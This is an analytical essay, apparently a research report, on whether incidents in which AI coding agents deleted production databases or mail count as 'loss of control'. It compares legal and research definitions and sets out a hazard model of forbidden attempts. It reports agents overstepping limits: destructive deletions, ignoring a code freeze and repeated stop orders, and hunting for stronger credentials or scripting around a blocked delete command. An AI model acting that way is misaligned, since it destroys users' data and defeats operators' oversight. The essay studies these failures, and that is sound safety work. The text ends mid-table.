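They then argued that the EU definition shouldn't be read so literally, and that the case belongs in a milder category. To find the boundaries, the team had reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. The team plotted these 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which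 includes both keeping the AI system from doing anything further and halting the process it has already started. The team compares this to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling, rather than standing the fallen ones back up. Destroyed data is like a fallen domino, so it doesn't by itself make an event persistent.

The team divided the resulting range into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is a sum of money borrowed from a US government threshold for national-level events.
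- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The remaining four scenarios, all of them about human extinction, fall here.

The team considers Replit's deletion a deviation. The PocketOS incident happened later, but it would surely count as one too. The agent's action took nine seconds, and there is no sign that anyone had to struggle to prevent another such action, although the rental firms felt the effects all weekend.

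People can cite this taxonomy for either side of the argument, because the team presents deviation as one of three degrees of loss of control but then writes that it is "not meaningfully captured" as loss of control and leaves it out of the rest of the study. The second statement is the team's considered view. Apollo Research, the team's own organization, likewise says in its summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), that policies on loss of control need not cover every minor deviation.

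Stix and colleagues give two arguments for keeping deviations out of the EU definition. The first is that no concrete scenario in the literature was as small as a deleted database. This is weak evidence, because the team had picked works on the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to discuss the loss of one investor's contact list. The second argument, based on the code's text, is better. The code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Under the code, any doubt about the list of risks should be resolved by considering that definition and how probable and severe the harm is. A company losing its recent bookings for three days falls far short of this standard.

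The code defines loss of control as a risk rather than an event, so a developer following it never has to decide whether the Replit deletion was loss of control. The developer does have to identify and assess the risk, taking serious incidents and near misses into account. A deviation can therefore be evidence about loss of control without being an example of it.

### Laws that ask for harm first

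California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, makes loss of control of a frontier model reportable only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The statute doesn't define loss of control, but these two cases wouldn't qualify under any definition because nobody was hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is reportable separately. This can include property damage without injuries, for instance when a model evades the control of its developer or user, but the risk must be of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

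The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". This means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Control plays no part in this. A badly designed system that obeys its operator perfectly can cause a serious incident.

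Only the last item could apply to a deleted database, and the definition doesn't make clear whether business records are property or how much harm is serious. Replit's case looks too small to qualify, because Lemkin recovered his data within about two days and few if any customers depended on it. PocketOS is closer, because several businesses handed over cars without knowing who had booked them, and its founder expected weeks of cleanup. It may better fit the code's definition of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If Railway had found no copy, the missing records would have been permanently lost.

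The definition is in force, but the duties that rely on it apply from different dates. Article 73 of the Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that covers uses such as medical devices and hiring but not most coding agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the article mainly concerns providers but also gives a role to the organizations that use such systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

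Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. It took effect on 2 August 2025, about two weeks after the Replit deletion, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, more than three months after PocketOS lost its data. Under the code, a developer that learns its model was involved in serious harm to property has 15 days to report it to the EU's AI Office. In both cases the model's developer was Anthropic, not Replit, Cursor or Railway.

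### Both cases, condition by condition

The table assumes that Lemkin had a code freeze in force, as he said, although outsiders have not seen his exact words.

| Definition | Condition | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice, European Commission | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguably met for "direct"; Lemkin could still stop the agent | Arguably met for "direct"; no sign that anyone had trouble stopping the agent |
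| | The risk is systemic | Not met by this event | Not met by this event |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The AI operates outside of anyone's control | Not met, except perhaps briefly | Not met, except perhaps for nine seconds |
| | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Not met | Not met |
| RAND, Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain the AI adequately | Met | Met |
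| | Consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic | Unintended; not catastrophic | Unintended; not catastrophic |
| Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The AI diverges from its authorized constraints | Met | Met |
| | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Not met; the rollback worked | Met for three days if the operator is PocketOS alone |
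| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least one of seven behaviors | Met; contrary to instructions | Met; beyond its intended scope |
| | Harm to humanity, if this applies to the whole list | Not met | Not met |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Undefined | Undefined |
| | Death or bodily injury | Not met | Not met |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One of the listed harms | Probably not met | Doubtful; possibly harm to property |
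| Huang and colleagues | The AI durably operates beyond effective control | Not met | Not met |
| | Consequences are irreversible | Not met | Not met for the data |
| Ying and colleagues | The action is unauthorized | Met | Met, by inference from the task |
| | It has an observable effect | Met | Met |
| | Nothing interrupts the effect | Met | Met; the recovery came later |
| Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues | Severity above the national threshold | Not met | Not met |
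| | The harm is hard to interrupt | Not met | Not met |

Only the definition by Ying and colleagues clearly covers both deletions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers them on its most natural reading, and the EU code does if one ignores the word "systemic". The other definitions would have to be stretched somewhat to cover them. The PocketOS agent was no harder to control than Replit's, but the PocketOS deletion comes closer to qualifying on two points, both times because the company needed someone else to recover its data.

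Answering the open questions about Replit would not change its column much. Even if the freeze had dropped out of the model's context, the deletion would still have been unauthorized, because the operator's decision applies whether or not the agent can see it.

### Early warning or a name for the emergency

The best argument for a broad definition is that people can observe the events it covers and respond to them. Huang and colleagues, who use a narrow definition, concede that loss of control so defined is fully observable only once nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. A regulator who waits for such an event will have no recorded cases until it is too late to act on them. Unauthorized deletions leave logs and happen often enough for people to learn from them.

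Official reporting could also reveal facts that companies otherwise keep private. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU code requires reports of serious incidents to include a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Replit promised a similar review but seems never to have published it. If the reporting duty covered smaller events, Replit would at least have had to submit one to the AI Office.

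Supporters of a broad definition can also point to ordinary usage. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean in aviation that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in road safety that a car has swung away from where the driver was steering. Most people would agree that a driver who skids has lost control, even if the car is undamaged. But the same survey found the term applied to missing radioactive material and to unauthorized access to personal data, so usage in other fields does little to decide between definitions.

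The main argument against a broad definition is that it counts unlike events together. The number of deleted databases might rise because of careless token management or because more people use agents, and the rise would then be weak evidence about whether people will be able to stop a future AI system. Early warning doesn't require a broad definition either, because researchers can measure warning signs without calling them loss of control. For example, Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a model near zero on any of them gets a low combined score. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models carried out a harmful aim undetected in 400 simulated test cases.

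That is a strong correlation, but the team built the test scenarios from the same factors as the score, which should make the results easier to predict. The method would also be poor at detecting accidents like the one at PocketOS, because it counts a failure only when the monitor doesn't notice what the agent did, and Cursor's agent described its actions as soon as Crane asked. Anyone who relies on such warning signs will still need to record honest mistakes separately.

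The case for a narrow definition is that catastrophic and existential threats need a different kind of planning. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 Safety Report's wording because it limits the term to those threats. The more drastic measures he discusses include cutting off networks, denying an AI system computing power and, in the worst case, shutting down electricity supplies. These would be excessive for a deleted volume. PocketOS needed a token with fewer permissions and a delay before deletion, and Railway extended its delay soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher does include a category called accidental loss of control, but he uses it for situations such as a society too dependent on AI systems to switch them off, or many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene.

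Defining the term narrowly also avoids the false alarms that worry Stix and colleagues, so people still take it seriously when it describes an AI system that nobody can shut down.

A narrow definition works only if people can recognize when it applies, and they may not be able to. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues, who favor a fairly narrow definition, warn that loss of control can be gradual, so it may be hard to tell when it happens, especially beforehand. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas earlier writers mostly imagined a single threshold. If loss of control does happen by degrees, a term reserved for the final stage is of little use to people at earlier stages.

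Even so, the narrow meaning of "loss of control" seems better. The objections to it are good reasons to record smaller events and watch for gradual change, but people can do both without calling each event a loss of control. "Unauthorized action with an uninterrupted effect" is an awkward phrase, but it describes the Replit and PocketOS incidents accurately, and someone with the logs and the operator's instructions could usually check whether it applies.

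## Agent failure, operator error or ordinary software failure

Even if the PocketOS deletion wasn't loss of control in the narrow sense, it was still a failure, and people disagree about whose. In an ordinary software failure, a program does harm by following its fixed instructions, as when a cleanup job empties the wrong folder because of a typo. In an operator error, a person gives a wrong command or grants access they should have withheld. In an agent failure, the AI model chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for. One event can fit more than one of these categories.

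Engineers who object to the phrase "loss of control" usually rely on an argument about access:

1. The agent did only what its credentials allowed.
2. A careful operator would have withheld those credentials.
3. A person or a script with the same access could have done the same damage.
4. So nobody lost control of anything. Somebody set up the access badly.

The Stack leaned toward operator error in the Replit case, asking whether AI tools should be anywhere near production and whether Lemkin had read the manual. The argument is stronger in two other cases because the people responsible made it themselves. In one, an engineer publicly took the blame. In the other, Amazon blamed "user error" by one of its own engineers.

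### What Alexey Grigorev approved

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. He manages its course platform with Terraform, a tool he also teaches. An engineer describes servers, networks and databases in text files, and Terraform builds them and records what it has built in a state file. Its "plan" command shows the changes it would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes everything listed in the state file.

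In February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website onto the same infrastructure. The agent advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He has described the evening of 26 February twice, in a postmortem under the name alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Together they give this sequence:

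1. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build all of it again. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent began building at once. He saw the long list of new items and stopped it partway.
2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
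3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across in a compressed archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent had trouble deleting some duplicates one at a time, and announced that it would run "destroy" instead because this was cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought that made sense. The state file now listed the production system, and Terraform deleted it.

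Grigorev therefore approved the command but not what it did, which makes the case harder to classify than Replit or PocketOS. His two accounts differ slightly on how actively he approved it. In the postmortem he writes that he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it". In both, he believed the command would delete only the duplicates. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, whether an action is authorized depends on the state of the environment, and Grigorev had authorized "destroy" for a state that no longer existed.

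Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that explains only part of what happened. The missing state file led Terraform to create duplicates. Had the file stayed missing, "destroy" would have removed only those duplicates and left production intact. Terraform could delete production only because the agent restored the old file.

The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that hosted it, still had a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account. He upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev then counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers and found all the homework visible, but he doesn't give an earlier count for comparison. His nightly snapshots ran at 2 a.m.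 and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so if AWS restored the latest of these, a day's submissions may be missing, though he doesn't mention any such loss.

The automatic summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* leaves out the recovery, as the monitor's entries on Replit and PocketOS do. It attributes the harm to the "use and malfunction" of the AI system, without separating Grigorev's part from the agent's. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and he told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude.

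### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

Amazon introduced the coding agent Kiro in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December, and that this interrupted the system for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

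Amazon confirmed part of this. A spokesperson told Reuters that the event had interrupted a single service, which a statement on Amazon's website identified as Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending. The statement said the interruption affected one of AWS's 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to The Decoder. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It has since required a second engineer's review for access to production.

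The rest of the account depends on the newspaper's sources. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't say how long it lasted or what Kiro did. It also calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Earlier, it had told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies can be true if the second incident affected only Amazon's internal systems, but someone who read only the statement might conclude that there was no second incident.

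Amazon's explanation also leaves it unclear whether Kiro asked for authorization before the deletion and, if it did, whether the engineer understood the request. The company says that by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The broad permissions explain only why AWS accepted the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

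### Using access that somebody granted

The first premise, that the agent did only what its credentials allowed, is true of Grigorev's agent and apparently of Kiro. But it is true of almost everything an agent can do, because an agent can exceed its credentials only by exploiting a security flaw. An accountant who transfers a company's savings to a private account also uses only the access the company granted. If the premise were a reason not to call an incident loss of control, it would apply equally to an agent that used a valid administrator login to disable its own off switch.

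The premise fits PocketOS less well, because nobody had given the agent the token it used. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) draws the lesson "A prompt asks; architecture enforces" from the case. That is good advice for preventing another deletion, but it doesn't follow that the agent's choice played no part in this one.

### What careful operators withhold

The evidence for the second premise is strong. Grigorev kept development and production in one Terraform project, ran the agent without permission prompts, and had no deletion protection on the database. He has since added that protection, a nightly copy that Terraform cannot reach, and a rule that he runs every Terraform command himself. The Financial Times reports that Amazon's engineer would normally have needed a second person's approval but did not in this case.

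But precautions have drawbacks, and operators have to accept them before they know whether the precautions were needed. An agent can't do much important work without access to anything important. Grigorev considers separate cloud accounts for development and production right for a larger team but excessive for a one-person project, and he accepts the remaining risk.

Withholding access is also hard in practice. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. AWS previewed separate identities for agents in early December 2026, almost a year after the Kiro outage, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. It also previewed Greenlight, a service that turns a company's policies into fixed rules on what its agents can do, according to Millward's *AWS Greenlight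 Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026). These products suggest that AWS doesn't expect its customers to solve the problem just by being careful.

Blocking one dangerous command may not be enough. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a post in which someone blocked OpenAI's Codex from running the usual command for deleting files, and the agent wrote a short program that deleted them anyway. This anecdote is secondhand, but it matches the limits Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for rules that only match text. An operator also has to keep the agent away from the data.

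Even where the premise is true, it shows only that the operator made a mistake, and the agent may have made one too. Grigorev was careless with his permissions, and his agent overwrote a state file and then ran a command that relied on it. He would not have lost the database without both his carelessness and the agent's actions.

### A person, a script and an agent

The third premise is certainly right about people. GitLab, a company that hosts code for programmers, lost production data on 31 January 2017 in an accident that involved no AI. It kept its live database on a primary server and a continuously updated copy on a secondary one. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the copying failed under heavy load, so engineers had to empty a folder on the secondary and start again. The copying tool then hung. An engineer guessed that it had left files behind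 and tried to empty the folder again, but mistakenly ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 GB of data was already gone.

The backups failed too. GitLab's daily backup job had been using the wrong version of the backup program, and the mail server had rejected the warning emails. The company recovered most of its data only because an engineer had taken a snapshot for testing about six hours earlier. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours. GitLab estimates that it permanently lost changes affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

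That is more permanent damage than anyone has shown in the Replit, PocketOS or DataTalks.Club cases. The mistake also closely resembled the one at PocketOS, since both the engineer and the agent relied on a guess and acted on the wrong target. Still, nobody would say that GitLab had lost control of its engineer.

A script differs from an agent in that its programmers fix in advance what it will do. Part of the heavy load in GitLab's outage came from a script, a background job that was deleting an employee's account after a troll had reported the employee for abuse. Anyone who read the code could have known that the job would delete whichever account reached it. The damage it did was an ordinary software failure, as was the failed backup job.

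An agent chooses its steps as it works. In Grigorev's case, Terraform's "destroy" command behaved like a script and deleted what the state file listed. But the agent itself chose to unpack the archive over the current state file, and to switch from deleting duplicates one by one to using "destroy". Grigorev says he would never have combined those two steps by hand, because he knows exactly what the combination does. According to the Financial Times, Amazon engineers gave Kiro an issue to resolve, and the agent chose deletion as the solution.

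Giving an AI agent access to a database is riskier than giving a script the same access, because the operator can read the script first. With an agent, the operator accepts every action the access permits, including ones nobody has thought of. Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but this time an AI agent did. That is fair, but it would apply to any tool involved, so it matters less than what the operator could check beforehand.

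Amazon's retail website failed several times in one week in early 2026, after the Kiro incident. Amazon said that only one of these failures involved AI tools directly. In that case, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer had a chance to judge the advice before acting on it, which distinguishes this failure from the Kiro incident, where the agent took the action itself, as the Financial Times describes it.

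The reply refutes the claim that these are ordinary software failures, but it doesn't establish loss of control, because the GitLab engineer also chose which steps to take. An agent that picks a bad step is more like an employee who makes a mistake than like a faulty script, and a company can keep control of employees who make mistakes.

Grigorev could still stop the agent, so the conclusion that no control was lost is right in that respect. He interrupted Claude Code in the middle of "apply" that same evening, and it stopped. He could presumably have interrupted "destroy" as well, but he saw no reason to because he didn't know that the state file had changed. Someone who can stop an agent can still fail to oversee it if they don't understand what it is about to do. The argument about access leaves out this failure of oversight because it covers only what the agent could reach.

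### Attempts, openings and e = a × b

The dispute between "user error" and "AI error" becomes clearer with a formula. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats an agent's run as a series of attempts, and splits the chance of harm at each one into two factors:

*e* = *a* × *b*

- *a* is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its authorized scope.
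- *b* is the probability that such an attempt takes effect, because nothing in the environment blocks it.
- *e* is the probability that an action outside the authorized scope takes effect at that attempt.

All three apply to a run still in progress, given everything that has happened in it so far. Intent doesn't matter, so an honest mistake counts toward *a* as much as a deliberate violation does.

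Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action at 2% of its steps and the environment lets half of those attempts through. Then *e* is 2% × 50%, or 1%. In 1,000 steps, the agent makes about 20 forbidden attempts and about 10 succeed. If the operator tightens the permissions until only 5% get through, *e* falls to 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 steps. The agent is no more obedient than before, because it still makes about 20 forbidden attempts. A developer could also reach 0.1% by keeping the original permissions and training the agent until it attempts forbidden actions at only 0.2% of its steps.

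| | *a* | *b* | *e* per step | At least one harmful action in 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, loose permissions | 2% | 50% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Original agent, tight permissions | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| More obedient agent, loose permissions | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

Counting deleted databases alone doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. The difference appears when the second agent runs on a system whose owner hasn't tightened any controls.

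The last two columns assume that the risk is the same at every step and that the agent never finishes or gives up early. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a similar calculation at the company's conference in December 2026, saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The correct figure is closer to 37%.

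Real runs do end, and Bouke's full model allows for this. If *h* is the chance that a run ends at any given step, whether by success, by a safe stop or by harm, then the chance of harm within *K* steps is:

*F*(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ]

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing harm at each step and a 9% chance of finishing or stopping safely, so *h* is 10%. The chance that the run ends in harm is at most 1% / 10%, or 10%, however long it lasts. An agent that stops to ask for help more readily is therefore safer, even if *a* and *b* stay the same.

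Bouke assigns most safeguards to one factor or the other. Training and instructions mainly affect *a*, while isolation, permissions and careful handling of credentials mainly affect *b*. The experiment by Ying and colleagues changed only *a*, because the forbidden tool worked whether or not the agent could see the rule. Amazon's mandatory review and Grigorev's deletion protection mainly change *b*.

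The argument about access amounts to a claim that *b* was too high, which is true in all these cases. But *e* is a product, and a high *b* does no harm until an agent attempts something it shouldn't. Showing that the permissions were too broad therefore doesn't establish how often the agent makes such attempts.

### What the measurements can show

Few experiments measure both factors. Bouke cites one by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), reported in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. The team gave two models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. In one setting the software blocked prohibited transfers, and in another it recorded them but let them through. On prompts that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and carried one out in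 41%. When the same model had no tools and could only answer in text, it never gave advice that broke the rules.

The 82% and 41% come from different settings, although Bouke treats them as *a* and *a* × *b* from the same runs, which would make *b* 50%. The team measured the 82% where the software blocked prohibited transfers and the 41% where it let them through, and in the permissive setting *b* should have been 100%. The model may have behaved differently in the two settings. In one example, it attempted a single $2,000 transfer when the software would block it, and two $1,000 transfers when the software wouldn't.

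The gap may instead come from how the rates were calculated. The paper gives 100 as the number of runs behind the two figures, although the design had 50 in each setting. If 41 violations went through and the team divided by all 100 runs, the rate in the permissive setting alone was also 82% (41 of 50), and the gap exists only because half the runs were blocked by design. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened. The 82% is the safer figure to rely on, but it comes from an older model and from prompts that the team designed as stress tests. Yu and colleagues expect lower rates in everyday use.

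Bouke also cites an experiment that measured both in the same runs. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, so *a* is 92% per run, *b* is 13% and *e* is 12%. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 runs, but they show that the success rate alone can be a poor guide to how often an agent attempts a prohibited action.

Bouke warns that the formula is "not a causal separation" between the agent and its environment. How often an agent attempts something forbidden depends on the tools it has and on what the system has already blocked. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on what the agent chose to try. In the invented online shop, blocking the agent's action in the database lowered *b* for that action but raised *a* for the next, because it led the agent to look for a stronger login.

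The worked example therefore reaches 0.1% only if *a* stays at 2% after the operator tightens the permissions. If refusals push the agent into looking for other routes and *a* rises to 6%, *e* comes to 0.3%. Tighter permissions are still worthwhile, because 0.3% is much better than 1%, but the remaining risk is three times the expected 0.1%.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare how often agents and engineers with the same access attempt something they shouldn't, including attempts its systems block. A count of outages would mostly measure how well Amazon manages its permissions.

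## Disobeying an explicit instruction

A count of forbidden attempts doesn't show why an agent made them. Perhaps nobody told the agent about the prohibition, or it misjudged what a command would do, or it read the prohibition and went ahead anyway. Computing and Tom's Hardware used "goes rogue" in their headlines about PocketOS and Replit. The phrase suggests that the agent knowingly disobeyed, but the public evidence doesn't establish that in either case.

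An agent defies an instruction only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody with authority over the task gave the instruction.
2. The instruction was still in the model's input when the agent acted.
3. The agent understood it.
4. The agent recognized that it applied to this action.
5. The agent took the action anyway, although nobody had lifted the instruction.

"Understood" and "recognized" can have modest meanings here. An agent understands a rule if it can correctly sort commands into allowed and forbidden. It recognizes that the rule applies if it has classified this command as forbidden. Neither requires the agent to resent the rule or want anything for itself.

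### Four agents and one database

In the invented online shop, suppose that four agents each delete the production table of orders with the same command.

- The uninformed agent's developer asked for passing tests and never mentioned production.
- The forgetful agent received an order to change nothing in production, but compaction dropped the order from the model's input before the deletion.
- The mistaken agent still has the order in its input but takes the production address for the staging one.
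- The defiant agent writes in its reasoning, the working text a model produces before it acts, that the table is in production and that the developer has forbidden changes there. It then deletes the table because the tests won't pass otherwise.

| Agent | Given | In view | Understood | Recognized as applying | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | No | – | – | – | – |
| Forgetful | Yes | No | – | – | – |
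| Mistaken | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Defiant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shop loses the same orders in each case, but the fix differs. A clear instruction might have stopped the uninformed agent, a better summary might have stopped the forgetful one, and checking the address might have stopped the mistaken one. The defiant agent is more worrying because it disobeyed even though it had the instruction, remembered it, and knew which address it was using.

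Disobeying an instruction doesn't determine whether any of the four deletions counts as loss of control. Under the broad definition by Ying and colleagues, all four qualify if they were outside the authorized scope, regardless of what the agent knew. None qualifies under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the developer can still close the program.

PocketOS's agent seems to have been partly uninformed and partly mistaken. Nobody has produced an instruction that forbade the deletion, and the agent later wrote that it had guessed the volume was only for staging. Replit's agent could have been forgetful or defiant, depending on whether the code freeze instruction was still in its input.

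### Opus 5 and the disposable database

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to a personal web project's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer let the agent explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure by itself. Within ten minutes, the agent had wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

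The command responsible was Prisma's harmless-sounding "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that older versions of the tool plan changes using a "shadow database", a disposable second database in which Prisma replays the project's past changes. Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run, without asking. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped production and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes. Two tables disappeared entirely because that set had no record of them.

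According to Antipov's headline, the model confused production with a test environment, which is possible. The agent may instead have known that the address was production's but not that this option would erase whatever database it was given. Either way, it didn't realize the command would delete live data. The accounts don't mention any instruction to leave production alone, and the developer had granted access to it. Prisma's documentation warns users against giving the same address for both databases, but there is no sign that the agent had read the warning, so it was probably uninformed as well as mistaken.

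The case is reasonably well confirmed. The accounts seem to come from the developer's own posts, but Prisma, whose tool wiped the data, treats the event as real and can explain how it happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July and notes that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. One report stored with the entry places the event in early August, which can't be right, because Antipov and Madden both published on 30 July.

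Madden concludes that such deletions "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools. That is persuasive when a command silently erases a database, but less so when agents bypass warnings that block their way, another habit Madden describes. Even then the tools are partly at fault, because the error message often includes the option that switches the warning off. It would be harsh to call an agent defiant for overriding a warning by following the message's own instructions.

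### A researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She had told it "don't action until I tell you to", which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which she says lost the instruction. The agent then started deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

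If Yue is right, the agent disobeyed because it had lost her instruction, but she had not ruled out other causes. She had searched the agent's settings files beforehand and removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

Compaction can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Nuclear option". Yue's orders were clear and only minutes old. If they reached the model, the agent came close to defiance. If the harness held new messages back until the model had finished its current round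 of commands, the model never saw the orders and so didn't defy them. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a log of the model's input. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and end the program there.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is also based on Yue's account. Reports of the damage vary. The database entry mentions only an attempt to delete emails, while Particle.news ran the headline *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. At a trade fair the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*). Yue's posts and screenshots are good evidence that the agent ignored her, but weaker evidence of why.

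### A candidate for real defiance

The closest public match for the defiant agent may be a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025). In December 2025, a user asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to investigate why a dashboard wrongly showed two test runs as still in progress. The agent deleted log folders on two remote machines, which it took for leftovers, and made things worse with its repairs. The user then told it to "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order, then killed processes and tried to start others. Part of this happened in Cursor's Plan Mode, where the model has a standing instruction to make no changes.

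That would satisfy the first two conditions and probably the third. But the instruction contains a conflict, because getting two machines into the correct state normally involves running commands. The agent may therefore have taken "run" to mean starting the tests. That reading would excuse some of the commands, but not the attempts to start processes or the changes to a second machine that the user had told it to leave alone.

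The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the agent wrote the account after the user asked it to compile its own bug report. Cursor's staff asked for request numbers and a screenshot of the agent running a command against the order. Neither appears in the thread, which the forum later closed automatically.

### What happened in 1,800 runs

Experiments can show what was in a model's input, which these cases can't. The one by Ying and colleagues, which compared agents that could still see a rule with agents whose summary had lost it, is the most thorough test of forgetful agents. In its main round the team varied three factors independently:

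- Pressure. Some prompts added urgency, such as an approaching release, without changing what the agent was allowed to do.
- Missing rules. In some runs a summary replaced the history partway through and left out the prohibitions.
- Opportunity. In some runs a forbidden tool became available after the agent had completed the permitted steps. The permitted way to finish always remained open.

Five models each ran six tasks under all eight combinations, five times per combination, which makes 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without pressure.

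| | No forbidden tool | Forbidden tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0 of 300 | 28 of 300 (9.33%) |
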